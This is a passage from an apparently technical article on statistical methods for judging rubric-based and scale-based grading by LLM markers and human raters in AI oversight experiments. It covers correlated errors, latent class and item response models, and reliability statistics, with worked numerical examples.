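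Unclear wording seems to explain little of the disagreement, since which criterion the physicians were judging accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in it. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the patient's message was ambiguous or lacked context, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. Disagreement was no more likely when the medical question itself was uncertain. With so few verdicts per case, the analysis can't distinguish two reasonable readings of a response from one physician's mistake, so it doesn't show how many of these disagreements a better rubric could prevent.

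### How often are the verdicts wrong?

For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as marker, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, roughly matching the physicians' agreement with each other. F1 combines the share of the marker's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria the answer meets that the marker finds. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues marked partial replications of five papers by hand and treated those marks as true. Their chosen marker, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the much more expensive o1 and 0.49 for random guessing.

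F1 is not enough to correct a score. If 77% of criteria are met, a marker with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.50 has a macro F1 of 0.71. So does one with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.68. The first accepts half of the unmet criteria and the second about a third. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would give different corrections for the two markers, so someone who knows only the F1 cannot tell which correction to use.

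The HealthBench figure also covers only the shared criteria, because those are the ones several physicians judged across many responses. In the study of Google's answers, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation, and these may be easier or harder to judge than the shared ones.

Results from 2026 are similar. Teaching assistants had marked college students' chemistry answers against 27 criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch's framework, using Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with them on 78.0% of 819 verdicts. Adding five marked examples to the prompt raised agreement to 80.7%. Rao and Callison-Burch also had two models mark reports by three AI research systems against 931 criteria. The models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, and disagreed about twice as often on criteria that required critical analysis (27.9%) as on those that required listing or depth (14% to 15%). One model scored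 OpenAI's system 0.62 and the other scored it 0.77. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant with only one of the models.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. One marker rejected an answer that described the right filter for finding public code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter necessary, though the rubric didn't require this. Another marker, checking whether a coding agent had read each file before editing it, wrongly accepted an edit because the agent had just created the file. Models also struggle with some criteria that sound mechanical. In *RubricEval* (2026), all four markers did poorly at judging whether an answer had the required format, which a short program can often check.

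### Ten criteria, all required

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a correct answer must meet them all. The marker judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the answer meets it, and its errors are independent. A correct answer passes only if all ten verdicts are right, which has probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. An answer that fails one criterion passes only if the marker misses that fault and gets the other nine verdicts right, which has probability 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03. The procedure therefore rejects nearly all wrong answers, but it also rejects about 40% of correct ones.

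Real markers can err mostly in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions, including the one about the refrigerator. Each answer contained a random selection of its question's ten required claims. Distractors, sentences on the same topic that said something else, often replaced the missing claims. Zhu therefore knew which claims each answer contained without relying on a human marker.

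The model returned usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong, close to the 5% assumed above. But it accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. If errors are independent and occur at these rates, a fully correct answer passes with probability 0.999¹⁰ = 0.99, and an answer that is missing one claim passes with probability 0.999⁹ × 0.104 = 0.10.

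| Answer | 95% accuracy both ways | Zhu's measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten criteria | 60% | 99% |
| Lacks one | 3% | 10% |
| Lacks two | 0.2% | 1% |

So two markers with almost the same overall accuracy produce very different scores. In Zhu's data, only six of the 180 answers contained all ten claims, but the model gave nine answers full marks, so at least three of those full marks were wrong. False acceptances do the most damage when few answers are correct, as in the HIV survey.

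The physicians' disagreements on HealthBench imply that the first column can apply to people too. If each criterion had one true verdict and the physicians erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 13% of the time. A physician marking an answer that met ten such criteria would then mark all ten as met only about a quarter of the time. A clearly good answer would probably do better, since physicians mostly disagreed about borderline ones.

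Lowering the pass mark can reduce false rejections. With 95% accuracy on each of ten criteria and a pass mark of nine, 91% of fully correct answers pass. But so do 65% of answers that lack one requirement, and the Youden index falls from 0.57, when all ten are required, to 0.27. If every wrong answer lacked three requirements, only 0.5% of them would pass, and lowering the pass mark would raise the index from 0.60 to 0.91. The best pass mark therefore depends on how many requirements the wrong answers lack.

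AI assistance may change that. Suppose two groups of overseers each have an accuracy of 0.60, Zhu's error rates apply, and an answer must meet all ten criteria to pass. The unaided group's wrong answers miss three criteria and almost never pass, so the group scores 0.594. The assisted group's wrong answers miss only one and pass more often, so that group scores 0.635, about four points higher, even though it gives no more correct answers.

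The calculations so far assume independent errors, but errors can cluster in particular answers. If a marker judges nine answers in ten perfectly and gets half of the verdicts wrong on the tenth, its accuracy is still 95%, but a fully correct answer passes 90% of the time instead of 60%. Errors can also cluster on particular criteria. Of the 85 errors in Zhu's data, 25 fell on five of the 130 criteria. Each criterion was applied to about 14 answers, so the marker got more than a third of its verdicts on those five wrong. An overseer whose answer lacks one of those claims has a much higher than 10% chance of passing.

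### Correcting for the rubric as well as the marker

Faults in the rubric and errors by the marker combine much as they did for matching. Let m be the probability that a correct answer really meets every criterion, and l the probability that a wrong answer does, because its fault lies in something the rubric leaves out. Write A₁ for the marker's probability of passing an answer that meets the rubric, and A₀ for its probability of passing one that doesn't. Then

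P(accept, if correct) = m·A₁ + (1 − m)·A₀,

P(accept, if wrong) = l·A₁ + (1 − l)·A₀,

and the difference between them, the Youden index of the whole procedure, is (A₁ − A₀)(m − l).

With Zhu's rates, A₁ = 0.99 and, if failing answers lack one criterion, A₀ = 0.103. If 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones meet the rubric, the procedure accepts 90.1% of correct answers and 28.0% of wrong ones. An overseer with a true accuracy of 0.80 then scores 0.777. The error is small only because the correct answers rejected nearly offset the wrong answers accepted. Correcting for the marker's errors alone gives (0.777 − 0.103) / 0.887 = 0.76, the share of answers that meet the rubric. Correcting for the rubric as well gives (0.777 − 0.280) / 0.621 = 0.80.

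Checking verdicts against the answers is enough to measure the marker's rates. But measuring m and l requires experts to judge whole answers without the rubric, because an expert who follows the rubric will repeat its omissions. The formula also uses one value of A₀ for every failing answer, although correct answers that fail an unnecessary criterion probably fail fewer criteria than wrong answers do.

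### Weights that do not track correctness

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for faults. An answer that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9, even if the one it fails is that the dose is safe. An answer that gets everything important right but leaves out two helpful details scores 0.8. Any pass mark that accepts the second answer also accepts the first.

Negative weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lin, Liu and colleagues give ordinary requirements 5 or 10 points and critical flaws −15. If the positive weights add up to 100, an otherwise perfect report with one critical flaw still scores 0.85. They are stricter about false evidence, and give no credit for a conclusion if a fact it depends on fails verification.

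When a lenient marker wrongly records "met", the score rises if the criterion describes something good, but falls if the criterion is negative, meaning it describes something to avoid. Telling which effect is larger requires gold labels for both types of criteria.

PaperBench shows how much partial credit can affect a score. Its criteria cover whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues note that matching results would be enough to define a replication, and say they added the other two kinds to reward partial progress. In their tests, o1 averaged 43.4% on the code criteria alone and 24.4% on the full rubric with a similar set-up. A researcher can use either score to judge how far an agent got, but neither gives the share of papers it replicated.

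Some rubrics give no rule for combining criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studied language models choosing between two answers when one was better on some criteria and the other was better on the rest. The models often picked a winner without stating the extra assumption this required. In one test, 577 such picks did not depend on the order of the answers, and all of them went to the answer that met more criteria, even though the test had banned choosing on that basis. Agreement with a human marker can hide the unstated assumption, because the human may be making it too.

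### Does splitting improve the marking?

Smaller questions should be easier to judge, and separate verdicts reduce the risk that one impressive feature colors all the others. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND, tested whether splitting brings language models closer to expert scores. They compared five methods:

- a single prompt containing the whole rubric,
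- a version of that prompt rewritten by a language model,
- a separate yes-or-no verdict on each item in an existing list, added up at the end,
- a new set of weighted criteria that a language model derived from the rubric,
- a prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples.

The measure was the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. The results for GPT-4.1 were as follows.

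| Answers | Single prompt | Split into criteria or items |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Logs of an agent ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 |

For the first two sets, a model derived new criteria, and all five marking models did worse with the split rubric on both. The last two sets used existing lists of criteria. On the biology questions, splitting lowered the error of the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, but the gains for the other two were well within the margin of error on 48 answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once.

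These results are evidence against turning an overall judgment into criteria automatically, but weaker evidence against rubrics that experts write. The experts had scored each essay as a whole, which gave an advantage to methods that did the same. For the harmful requests, they had judged only whether the model complied, and an average over nine derived criteria gives partial credit where the experts gave none. The derived criteria also had weights fitted to synthetic answers, and Dev and colleagues think those weights did not carry over to real answers. All five markers were older models than those in use in late 2026.

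Splitting an answer into criteria shows the researcher where the errors are, even when it makes the score no more accurate. In Zhu's data, five criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, which a single overall score could not have shown.

### Several markers on one criterion

When gold labels are missing, latent class models can estimate markers' error rates from their agreement. In one use, several markers judge each pair of one answer and one criterion, and the hidden category is whether the answer meets the criterion. As in diagnostic testing, the markers are all judging the same fact, so a judgment that doesn't match it is an error. As before, three markers are enough if their errors are independent.

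The model assumes that each marker has the same error rates on all the pooled pairs. Zhu's five bad criteria and the difference between critical analysis and listing both suggest that these rates vary. Fitting the model to each criterion separately avoids the problem but requires many answers to the same question. HealthBench's 34 shared criteria have almost 870 cases each on average, but a criterion written for one conversation applies only to the responses to that conversation.

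Markers may also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best measurements of this. It compares ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation, and so might make different mistakes. The models judged 5,003 pairs, each consisting of an answer and a criterion, from seven public benchmarks with human labels.

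Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of pairs. Three language models judged the same 84 pairs, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent given the criterion and the human label. These seven sets mostly used graded levels rather than yes-or-no verdicts. On HealthBench, where the verdicts were binary, the language models repeated 44.4% of the errors on which a second model of Jev's type was most confident, compared with 24.8% expected.

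Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Among the pairs that several people had labeled, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on pairs where the labelers disagreed. The labels may also follow conventions that the written criteria leave out, which would make every marker wrong in the same direction. Either way, the markers share these errors, and combining their verdicts did not significantly beat the most accurate single marker.

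A latent class model would treat that agreement as accuracy. Suppose answers meet half of the criteria, and three markers are each right 80% of the time, whether or not a criterion is met. When one errs, each of the others also errs half of the time, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. Any two then agree on 80% of verdicts, so their covariance is 0.15. Dividing by 0.25 and taking the square root gives a Youden index of 0.77, when the true value is 0.60, and the model estimates that each marker is 89% accurate. Adding a human marker would help if the human made different mistakes.

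### Criteria as tests of the whole answer

If there is only one marker and the criteria take the place of the tests, the "sensitivity" and "specificity" calculated for each criterion no longer measure errors. This substitution treats each answer as having one hidden category, correct or incorrect, and the ten verdicts as ten fallible tests of it. The algebra still works, so the model will produce both numbers for every criterion.

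Two criteria can give different verdicts on the same answer and both be right, because they test different requirements. An answer with the right diagnosis and the wrong dose meets the criterion about the diagnosis and fails the one about the dose. Two blood tests for the same infection, by contrast, check the same fact, so if they disagree, one of them is wrong.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, all required, and the marker never errs. Half of the answers come from strong overseers, who meet each criterion with probability 0.9, and half come from weak overseers, who meet each with probability 0.3. Only 37.8% of answers are then correct (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³). A latent class model fits these data perfectly with two equal classes, and gives each criterion a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A researcher might wrongly conclude that 50% of answers are correct and that the marker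 often errs, even though more than a quarter of the answers in the better class fail at least one criterion.

The classes are therefore groups of answers that meet the criteria at similar rates. They may correspond to strong and weak overseers, or to long and short answers. If a question has two good approaches and different criteria fit each, the classes may be the two approaches. The criteria can also depend on each other within a class. In PaperBench, code that reproduces a result must also have run, so the verdicts on running and reproducing are not independent even among equally good submissions.

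Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, replace the single hidden category with several binary ones. On a fractions test, for example, one might be whether a pupil can find a common denominator, and another whether the pupil can subtract. Each skill is called an attribute, and a pupil's profile lists the attributes the pupil has. A table called a Q-matrix specifies which attributes each problem requires. In the simplest version, called DINA, a pupil with all the required attributes solves the problem with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A pupil who lacks at least one solves it with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

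For a medical answer, the attributes might be that the diagnosis is right and that the treatment is safe, which gives four possible profiles. A criterion that depends on both, with s = 0.05 and g = 0.10, would be marked as met for 95% of answers with both attributes and 10% of all others. The model estimates how common each profile is, and the experimenter can then count only answers with both attributes as correct. Separate attributes suit a rubric better than one hidden category because an answer can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

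Splitting an answer into criteria requires a larger model, since three attributes give 8 possible profiles and ten give 1,024. By the same counting as for three raters, an attribute tested on its own needs at least three criteria. If every criterion is its own attribute, each attribute gets only one verdict, and a marker's error can't be distinguished from a missing attribute. The experimenter then needs several markers per criterion again. The slip rate also combines marker errors with cases where a sound answer didn't mention the criterion. If the Q-matrix assigns a criterion to the wrong attribute, the estimated profiles will be wrong too.

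### Can reliability statistics replace gold labels?

Educational testing also offers statistics that require only one marker and no gold labels. The best known for yes-or-no items is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20. For K criteria,

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / V),

where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion, the sum runs over all criteria, and V is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria are unrelated, V equals the sum and KR-20 is zero. If answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises towards one.

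In Zhu's experiment, answers contained each claim about 55% of the time, so the variances of the ten claims summed to about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.5. The totals had a variance of about 4.7, which gives a KR-20 of about 0.52. This can't be read as the marker's reliability, because KR-20 was almost the same for the model's verdicts (0.5223) as for the error-free ones (0.5231).

The close match is partly luck. If the model's errors had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47 at the measured error rates. But the errors clustered within answers, which made the criteria look more related and raised KR-20 again. Only 13 questions remained in the analysis, so the difference is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

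Zhu then simulated sets of answers with different spreads of quality, keeping the marker's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all answers were equally likely to meet any criterion, to 0.68, when the likelihood varied from 10% to 90%. Realistic error rates had much less effect. Raising the rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by 0.04 for the widest spread. One simulated set with 20% errors had almost the same KR-20 (0.457) as a set with a narrower spread and 10% errors (0.451).

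The underlying effect is range restriction, in which a reliability coefficient falls because the things measured differ less from each other, even if the measurements are just as accurate. AI assistance could easily cause this. Suppose unaided overseers' answers have anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, and assistance moves them all to between 70% and 90%. Even with a perfect marker, KR-20 would fall from 0.73 to 0.18. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that assisted answers are harder to mark reliably.

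Two related statistics resemble the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index compares how far answers' underlying scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often the decision matches the one a much longer list of similar criteria would give. Zhu compared both with how often the model actually put an answer on the right side of the pass mark.

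| Pass mark | Actual accuracy | Dependability index | Livingston-Lewis | Livingston-Lewis with no marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

Neither statistic came close to the actual accuracy, and the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68 even for the error-free verdicts. Livingston-Lewis accuracy can still be useful for estimating whether an overseer's pass would hold under a different choice of criteria.

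Zhu's experiment used one marker and very artificial answers that contained the required claims word for word. Realistic answers would probably cause more errors. The accuracies in the table also leave out the 30 answers without usable verdicts. Counting those as wrong lowers the accuracy at a pass mark of five from 0.928 to 0.795. But the argument about KR-20 does not depend on these details, because the formula has no term for the marker. Zhu therefore recommends that researchers publish the spread of the scores with any reliability coefficient and, where they have gold labels, the marker's false acceptance and false rejection rates for each criterion.

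## Can a continuous scale of quality replace right and wrong?

One plan for an experiment can be better than another without either being right or wrong. Markers usually rate such work on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and a researcher can treat the ratings as fallible measurements of a single underlying quantity, the answer's quality. To calculate accuracy from these ratings, the researcher picks a point on the scale and counts every answer above it as correct.

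Dividing the quality scale at a threshold restores the two categories that the standard corrections need, but it violates two of their other assumptions. Markers misjudge answers near the threshold more often than excellent or terrible ones, so their error rates are not constant within a category. Their errors are also not independent, because all markers find the same borderline answers hard.

### Cutting the scale in two

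Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and answers above 0 are correct. Each rater perceives the quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and accepts the answer if the total is above 0. If two normal variables with mean 0 have correlation r, both are positive with probability

1/4 + arcsin(r) / 360°.

A rater's perception has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so it correlates with quality at 1/√1.25 = 0.894. The arcsine of that is 63.4°, so an answer is both correct and accepted with probability 0.25 + 63.4/360 = 0.426. Half of all answers are correct, so the sensitivity is 0.426 / 0.5 = 0.852. The specificity is the same by symmetry.

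The perceptions of two raters have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the arcsine of 0.8 is 53.1°. The probability that three such variables are all positive is 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of their three pairwise correlations divided by 720°. For quality and two raters, the arcsines add up to 180°, so the probability that an answer is correct and both raters accept it is 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. Half of all answers are correct, so both raters accept a correct answer 0.375/0.5 = 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.852² = 73%.

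The gap matters more for wrong answers. Both raters accept 39.8% of all answers, made up of 37.5% that are correct and 2.3% that are wrong. They therefore both accept 4.5% of the wrong answers, but would accept only 2.2% if their errors were independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe the general effect in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*: requiring two tests to be positive excludes fewer healthy people when the tests' errors are positively correlated than when they are independent.

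We can fit a latent class model to three of these raters. Each pair has a covariance of 53.1/360 = 0.148. By symmetry, the model puts half of the answers in each class, so the covariance equals 0.25 × J², where J is the Youden index. This gives J = 0.768 and a sensitivity of (1 + 0.768) / 2 = 0.88. The second column below repeats the calculation for the same raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 for quality.

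| | Quality varies widely (SD 1) | Quality varies little (SD 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Latent class estimate | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Both raters accept a correct answer | 75% | 58% |
| The same with independent errors | 73% | 56% |

The raters are equally good in both columns, but their sensitivity falls by ten points because more answers lie near the cut. The latent class model overestimates sensitivity by three or four points in each column.

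The two-class model fits the three raters' verdicts perfectly, so the researcher could not detect a problem from the data. Adding a fourth rater would hardly help. The four raters would unanimously accept 31.4% of answers, while the two-class estimates from three raters imply 30.6%, and establishing a difference that small takes thousands of answers.

### The same problem in epidemiology

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, because a test's error rates depend on the spectrum of patients. Brenner and Gefeller (1997) used simple models of an underlying trait measured with error and found that sensitivity and specificity typically varied strongly with the prevalence of the disease. But prevalence is only part of the explanation. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) compares two simulated populations in which 20% of people are ill.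 The test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in one, but 98% and 99% in the other, where fewer people lie close to the threshold. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* (2018) points out that, at a prevalence of around 50%, almost any test can look accurate if the sample consists of very ill and very healthy people.

The sensitivity and specificity of real diagnostic tests can vary with how common the disease is. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (2013) used 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses and found that prevalence had a statistically significant effect on sensitivity or specificity in eight of the meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity did not change in a consistent direction.

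The most worrying result for an oversight experiment comes from *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* (Heavner and Burstyn, 2015), which simulated a million children with a normally distributed exposure to a chemical that raised their scores on an autism scale. One of the error variances it used was 0.25, as in the example above. The measurement error was unrelated to the children's scores, but after exposure was split into high and low, sensitivity was higher among children with high autism scores and specificity was higher among the rest. High-scoring children tended to have more exposure, so those who were truly above the cut lay further above it, and error was less likely to put them in the wrong group.

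AI assistance can play the same role as the autism score. Suppose it raises average quality from 0 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, so that accuracy rises from 50% to 69%. The marker treats every answer as before, but their sensitivity is now 0.89 and their specificity 0.82, and they accept 67.3% of the assisted answers. If the researcher applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator with the unaided group's sensitivity and specificity, the assisted group's estimated accuracy is (0.673 + 0.852 − 1) / 0.705 = 0.745. The true gain is 19 points, but the researcher would estimate 17 points without the correction and 24 with it.

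### Averaging the ratings instead

The cut causes these errors, so the researcher could drop it and compare average ratings. If each rating equals the quality plus an error that averages zero, then however noisy the markers are, the assisted answers will be rated 0.5 higher on average, which is the true difference in quality.

*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) calls this classical measurement error and shows how to estimate its size from repeated measurements. Here, two ratings of the same answer have a covariance of 1, which is the variance of quality. Each rating has a variance of 1.25, so the error variance is 0.25. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so it is above 0 for 69% of answers. The researcher therefore recovers the right accuracy without gold labels, provided that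 0 is the boundary between right and wrong.

Keogh and White warn that the classical model is often unrealistic. People who keep food diaries misreport in ways that depend on what they actually eat and that recur from one diary to the next. A better description might be

rating = shift + stretch × quality + error,

with errors that are correlated across repeats. Repeated measurements cannot determine the shift, the stretch or that correlation, so Keogh and White suggest trying a range of plausible values for them.

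A lenient marker shifts scores upward, and one who avoids extreme ratings compresses them (a stretch below 1). A shift that applies equally to every answer cancels out when the researcher compares two groups. But if markers are lenient only towards polished writing, and AI assistance makes answers more polished, part of the measured gain comes from that leniency.

Ratings from 1 to 5 also fall short of the classical model because the step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 4 to 5.

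### Latent trait models

Latent trait models, which psychologists also call item response theory, estimate how each marker uses the scale. The graded response model is the usual choice for ordered ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, write the probability that an answer of quality θ receives a rating of at least k as

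P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the marker has a 50% chance of giving a rating of k or higher. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and a lenient marker has low ones. The discrimination α measures how sharply the marker's ratings respond to quality.

Suppose a marker with α = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 rates an answer with θ = 1. The probability of a 4 or better is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and the probability of a 5 is 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27, so the marker gives a 4 with probability 0.46. The probability of a 2 or less is only 0.05. With the same thresholds but α = 0.5, the marker would give this good answer a 5 with probability 0.44 and a 1 with probability 0.22.

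Many-facet Rasch models describe markers differently. In the version that Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply to ratings of summaries,

log [P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = quality − marker severity − dimension severity − step difficulty.

The dimensions are the separate aspects that markers rate, such as fluency. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for the step from 3 to 4, the marker prefers the 4 to the 3 with probability 0.62. For a marker whose severity is one unit higher, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. Because the model has no discrimination parameter, markers in it differ only in strictness and are all equally sensitive to differences in quality.

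A marker's severity is worth estimating when different markers score different answers. If a strict marker scored most of the assisted answers, the raw averages would understate the benefit of assistance. A Rasch model could correct for this as long as the markers scored some of the same answers. But it estimates only one severity per marker, so a marker's leniency towards a particular style would still raise the estimated quality of answers in that style.

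### Two classes with a continuous effect

In papers on diagnostic tests, "latent trait model" often means something else: a model that Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed in 1996. It keeps the two classes, ill and healthy, and adds a continuous value γ for each patient, which shifts the results of all the tests together. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, give the probability that test t is positive for an ill patient as

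Φ(aₜ + bₜγ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Healthy patients have an equation of the same form with a different a and b for each test. Averaging over γ gives an overall sensitivity of Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

With a = 1.5 and b = 1, a marker's overall sensitivity is 0.86, but it is 0.99 for correct answers with γ = 1 and 0.69 for those with γ = −1. In an oversight experiment, γ could be how easy the question is to mark. A higher γ does not make an answer more correct, because correctness depends only on the class. In the graded response model, by contrast, the researcher wants to know the continuous value itself, and there are no underlying classes. The Qu, Tan and Kutner model therefore suits questions that have a definite answer but vary in how hard they are to mark.

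The model needs at least five raters. With four, the patterns of verdicts supply 15 free numbers, too few to estimate the model's 17 unknowns. With five, there are 31 numbers and 21 unknowns. The model also restricts how raters can depend on each other. Within a class, the correlation between two raters' underlying leanings must be the product of two numbers, one for each rater. Suppose raters 1 and 2 consult one AI system and raters 3 and 4 consult another, so that the correlation is high within each pair and zero between pairs. The model can't represent this, because if the product for raters 1 and 3 is zero, one of them must have the number zero, and that rater can't be correlated with anyone.

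Cerullo and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with five kinds of dependence. It did acceptably on data generated from its own equations, but failed when correlations differed widely between pairs of tests, and was sometimes worse than a model that assumed independence. A more flexible model, the latent class multivariate probit, gives every pair its own correlation in each class and performed best overall. It had an advantage, though, because the data with widely differing correlations were generated from its equations. With five raters, it also has 31 unknowns to estimate from 31 free numbers in the data, so its estimates rely on prior assumptions about the correlations. Getting the correlations right mattered less when sensitivities were very high.

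Earlier simulations offered less guidance. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) also examined the Qu, Tan and Kutner model in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, but Cerullo and colleagues point out that its most flexible form often failed to converge in that study. Cerullo and colleagues also found that another study had let γ differ from test to test, which removes the dependence γ is supposed to capture. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluate another alternative, which adds terms for particular pairs of tests.

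### Where does "correct" lie on the scale?

A graded response model gives the same probabilities if we add 10 to every quality and threshold, or if we double them all and halve the discriminations. The scale therefore has no natural origin or unit, and researchers fix both by convention, usually by giving quality a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in whatever set of answers they have.

Markers look worse when the answers they mark vary less in quality. In the table above, the markers' errors were the same in both columns, but a model that sets the standard deviation of quality to 1 will estimate half the discrimination when quality varies half as much. Choi and colleagues treat a reliability of at least 0.7 as acceptable for a marker, and range restriction also affects whether a marker reaches that threshold.

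The convention of setting average quality to 0 can also hide a difference between groups. If a researcher fits the assisted and unaided answers separately, each group has an average quality of 0, and the estimates don't show the benefit of assistance. Fitting both groups together, with the same markers, solves this problem.

To decide which answers on the scale count as correct, the researcher needs a cutoff based on outside evidence. Experts can judge answers from across the scale, and the researcher can set the cutoff at the quality where they accept half. Alternatively, the researcher can mix in answers already known to be right or wrong and see where they fall. With either method, the cutoff has to represent the same level of correctness for assisted and unaided answers. If assisted answers read better than equally correct unaided ones, markers will place them higher on the scale, so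 the cutoff for assisted answers should be higher.

Choi and colleagues compare the distribution of qualities estimated from a language model's ratings with the distribution estimated from human ratings. They suggest that a large distance between the two can indicate that the language model is too lenient or too strict. But if each fit centers quality on 0, a language model that adds a point to every rating will have lower estimated thresholds and almost the same distribution of qualities, so comparing the distributions will miss most of its leniency.

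### What do the markers have in common?

A latent trait model estimates whatever makes the markers' ratings rise and fall together. The researcher hopes that this is correctness, but it may be the answers' length or style.

Suppose correctness and style are unrelated, and three language models each give ratings that correlate at 0.4 with correctness and 0.7 with style. Any two models' ratings then correlate with each other at 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65. A human expert ignores style and gives ratings that correlate at 0.8 with correctness, so the expert's ratings correlate with each model's at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

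A model with one trait fits these correlations perfectly. The estimated correlation with the trait is √0.65 = 0.81 for each language model and 0.32 / 0.81 = 0.40 for the expert. The expert therefore appears to be the worst marker despite being the best, and the trait correlates with correctness at only 0.4 / 0.81 = 0.50. Adding more language models of the same kind would make the trait estimates more precise without bringing them closer to correctness.

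Something like this happens with images. Choi and colleagues had seven language models rate text and images with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They fitted a graded response model to each marker's ratings and calculated

reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average estimation error variance).

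On image tasks, each language model rated consistently, with reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, but the ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings. Choi and colleagues describe this as a difference in what people and models measure. On text tasks, correlations with human ratings were moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5, and estimated quality rose with the human rating in the set of summaries they plotted. They describe the text result as a difference in how people and models use the scale, which rescaling might partly fix.

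Reliability also depended on the number of score levels. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for how natural a reply sounded with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95. A finer scale can give more information about a trait, but it still measures the same trait.

Cong and colleagues compared a panel of 17 openly available language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, with a panel of eight people. Both panels rated the same 1,600 news summaries, and a Rasch model fitted to each panel's ratings estimated the quality of each summary. The estimates had a reliability of 0.95 for the language models and 0.86 for the people, but the two sets correlated at only 0.37. Dividing by √(0.95 × 0.86) to allow for estimation error raises the correlation to 0.41, so adding more raters of the same kinds would not have made the panels agree much more.

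Restricting the panel to the three expert annotators and the seven largest language models raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.69. The five crowd workers, the smallest models, or both must have been responding to something else.

### Weighting markers by discrimination

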